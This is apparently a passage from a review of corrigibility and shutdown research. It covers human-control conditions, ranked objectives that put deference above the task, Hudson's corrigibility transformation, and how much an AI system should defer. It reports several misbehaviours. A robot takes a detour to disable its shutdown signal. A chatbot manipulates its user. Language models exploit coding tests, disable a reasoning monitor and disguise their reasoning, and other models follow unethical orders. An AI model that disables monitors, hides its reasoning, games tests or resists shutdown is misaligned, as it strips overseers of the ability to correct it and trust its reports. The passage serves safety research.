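Carey objects that a robot can pass the burn-in test, in which it obeys at first and checks whether its features can explain the orders, and still act badly afterward. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as a single action, which it always carries out in the bad way. During the burn-in, the person repeatedly orders the good action. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the test and does the bad action from then on. An assistant whose preference model omits accuracy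 could make the same mistake with two equally thorough answers, one true and one false.

### Conditions for human control

*Human Control* defines what a system and its user must do for shutdown to protect the user. It builds on a 2015 paper in which Nate Soares and colleagues called a system corrigible if it accepts correction and doesn't undermine people's attempts to provide it. The three conditions are:

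- **Obedience:** the system shuts down when the person asks, including any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect letting the system continue to be worse than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

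Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the system does no net harm on average. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. The system therefore continues only when doing so is at least as good as stopping. This makes the result at least as good as always shutting down, and caution ensures that shutting down is harmless.

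None of this requires the system to have a correct preference model, but it requires a lot of the person. Someone who can't check facts could still be vigilant by learning that the assistant's padding usually makes answers worse and refusing all of it. The raters in the earlier example assumed that thorough answers were accurate, so they would approve the padding and fail the condition.

Carey and Everitt also consider a system that decides for itself when it should stop. Such a system needs less supervision and, if it is cautious, is just as beneficial on average. But it no longer protects people if it misjudges what they want. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user then asks, yet still shuts down when it should because it has inferred the user's values. The same chatbot does harm if the user comes to care only about being obeyed.

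Designers can't program all three conditions directly, because vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility function. A designer who had that function would have little need for the safeguard. *Human Control* suggests approximations, such as having AI systems debate a plan in front of the person to support vigilance, and penalising large or irreversible effects to support caution. It expects some existing methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance to hold with certainty.

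### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids the need for a true utility function by splitting the system's objective into five separate ones. In order of priority, the system should wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this approach as a way to get corrigibility without uncertainty about preferences.

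The weights on these objectives enforce the ranking. Suppose the task's value can range from −10 to 10, and the weights are 73 for waiting, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 1 for the task. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so acting loses 146 points on this objective. It can gain at most 84 points from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task, or 145 in total. The system therefore waits whenever it can, however high its estimate of the action's value.

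In the running example, the predicted gain of 2.0 from padding would count only towards the task, and the assistant would still ask first. It can tell whether it has waited without knowing what people value, so leaving accuracy out of the task reward doesn't weaken its deference. Omissions can still affect the other objectives. The low-impact score, for example, measures how much an action changes the prospects for a list of auxiliary goals, and a designer can leave something important off that list.

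Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can do net harm. Nayebi's guarantee of a benefit, like the one in *Human Control*, relies on a vigilant person and a harmless shutdown. The system also asks about every action, which takes people's time and may make them less vigilant.

For a single decision, the theory allows for learned objectives, and its limit on the probability of a violation rises in proportion to the errors in those objectives and in planning. The theorem for longer tasks is much more restrictive, because its conditions on the weights can hold only if the system values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. Even then, the limit on the probability of a violation grows more than tenfold with each additional step, so it soon stops being informative. Nayebi acknowledges that current measures of honesty and impact work for short chats and would need richer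 data for agents that work for hours.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also ranks shutdown above everything else, but keeps uncertainty about people's preferences at the lower level. This would let a system learn from people without making shutdown depend on what it has learned.

### Accepting correction without asking first

Asking about every action is expensive, so Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead changes a system's goal so that it acts on its own but accepts updates, including shutdown. The method first gives the system a free way to refuse updates. For each action, the system predicts how well it would do by its original goal if it took that action and refused any update. It then receives this prediction as an immediate reward for choosing the action, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates:

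$$\text{new reward} = \text{predicted value if it refused updates} + \delta \;\text{(if it accepts them)}$$

The system maximizes only this immediate reward, which a later update does not reduce. Suppose a robot can go straight to a target, past a point where people may shut it down, or take a detour that disables the shutdown signal. Going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down and 5 on average if it accepts, while the detour is worth 9. If its designers only forbid it to refuse, the robot takes the detour. With the new reward, going straight and accepting shutdown scores 10 + δ, while the detour scores at most 9 + δ, so the robot goes straight and shuts down if told to.

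Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance before the first update request, under certain assumptions. The original goal must not include its own preservation, and changing the system's goal must not affect the outcomes of its actions. Interfering with updates must also have at least a small downside for the system, since otherwise nothing discourages it.

Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected that they intended to exploit the tests. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73.4% of the time. When their instructions gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. Hudson changed only the prompt, and expects that training on the transformed goal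 would make the behaviour more robust.

With the transformed goal, the models still tried to exploit the tests 92.2% of the time, because the method does not correct errors in the original goal. An assistant with the wrong thoroughness weight would keep padding its answers until someone noticed and corrected it. Hudson warns that a system can do significant damage before anyone requests an update, and that whoever controls the update channel could redirect the system to serve private interests.

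### What unconditional obedience gives up

Safeguards that make a system obey regardless of its estimate of a person's preferences give up the whole autonomy advantage, because the system also obeys when its estimate is right and the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the robot obey blindly in some rounds and use its own judgement in the rest, with the share of blind obedience shrinking to zero.

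A robot with a correct model still reaches the maximum advantage this way. If the model is missing a feature, the schedule only delays the harm, unless the designer stops reducing the share when signs of an omission appear.

An obedient system may also carry out harmful orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people often expect human subordinates to question or override illegal or unethical orders, such as commands to harm civilians. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that AI systems should likewise recognise when following an order could cause harm and intervene to prevent it.

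Evidence suggests that this concern is realistic. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the rates may differ today.

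*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes combining corrigibility with ethical limits on misuse as an unsolved problem. A designer could remove part of the difficulty by treating orders to stop differently from orders to act. An assistant could always stop when an authorised user tells it to, yet refuse to write something harmful. A malicious user could then interrupt its work but not direct it. The designer would still have to decide who counts as authorised, since a child, for example, might turn on a car's manual mode.

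Stopping isn't always harmless. *Human Control* gives the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, where switching it off directly could be dangerous. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances because the shutdown behaviour people want may vary between them. The system running the network might respond safely to a shutdown order by first handing control to human operators.

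### Choosing how much to defer

The balance between these risks depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how much harm it could do and how often people would stop it by mistake. A variation on Carey's game shows how they interact. Suppose people sometimes shut down a robot with a correct reward function, which loses the 1 point it would have earned, whereas a robot that weighed the order would rightly carry on. Suppose also that people always try to stop a faulty robot. If p is the probability of a fault and L is the possible loss, the built-in response is better as long as

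$$\text{rate of mistaken shutdowns} < \frac{p\,(L-2)}{2\,(1-p)}$$

| Probability that the reward function is wrong | Limit if the possible loss is 50 | Limit if the possible loss is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any rate | 17% |
| 1% | 24% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.15% |

If people noticed only half of the faults, the percentages would halve. A built-in response is worthwhile when the possible loss is large, even if faults are rare and people are fairly careless, but when the loss is small it is worthwhile only if there is a substantial chance of a fault or people are very reliable.

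Nobody can calculate the exact probability that a preference model is missing a feature, but some evidence should lower it. Examples are weights that stay the same across data sources, repeated ratings that leave little unexplained variation between answers, and experiments in which editing an answer has the effect the model predicts. A narrow posterior or high accuracy on familiar data should hardly lower it.

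The choice of safeguard depends partly on whether an action can be undone. If an assistant only drafts answers that its user can check and edit, mistakes are easy to undo, so it can act first and accept correction afterwards. Before an action that people can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the assistant should wait for approval even when it estimates that going ahead is much better. Approval protects people only if they can recognise the harm in time. If they can't, the designer needs to add an independent check or prevent the system from taking that kind of action.
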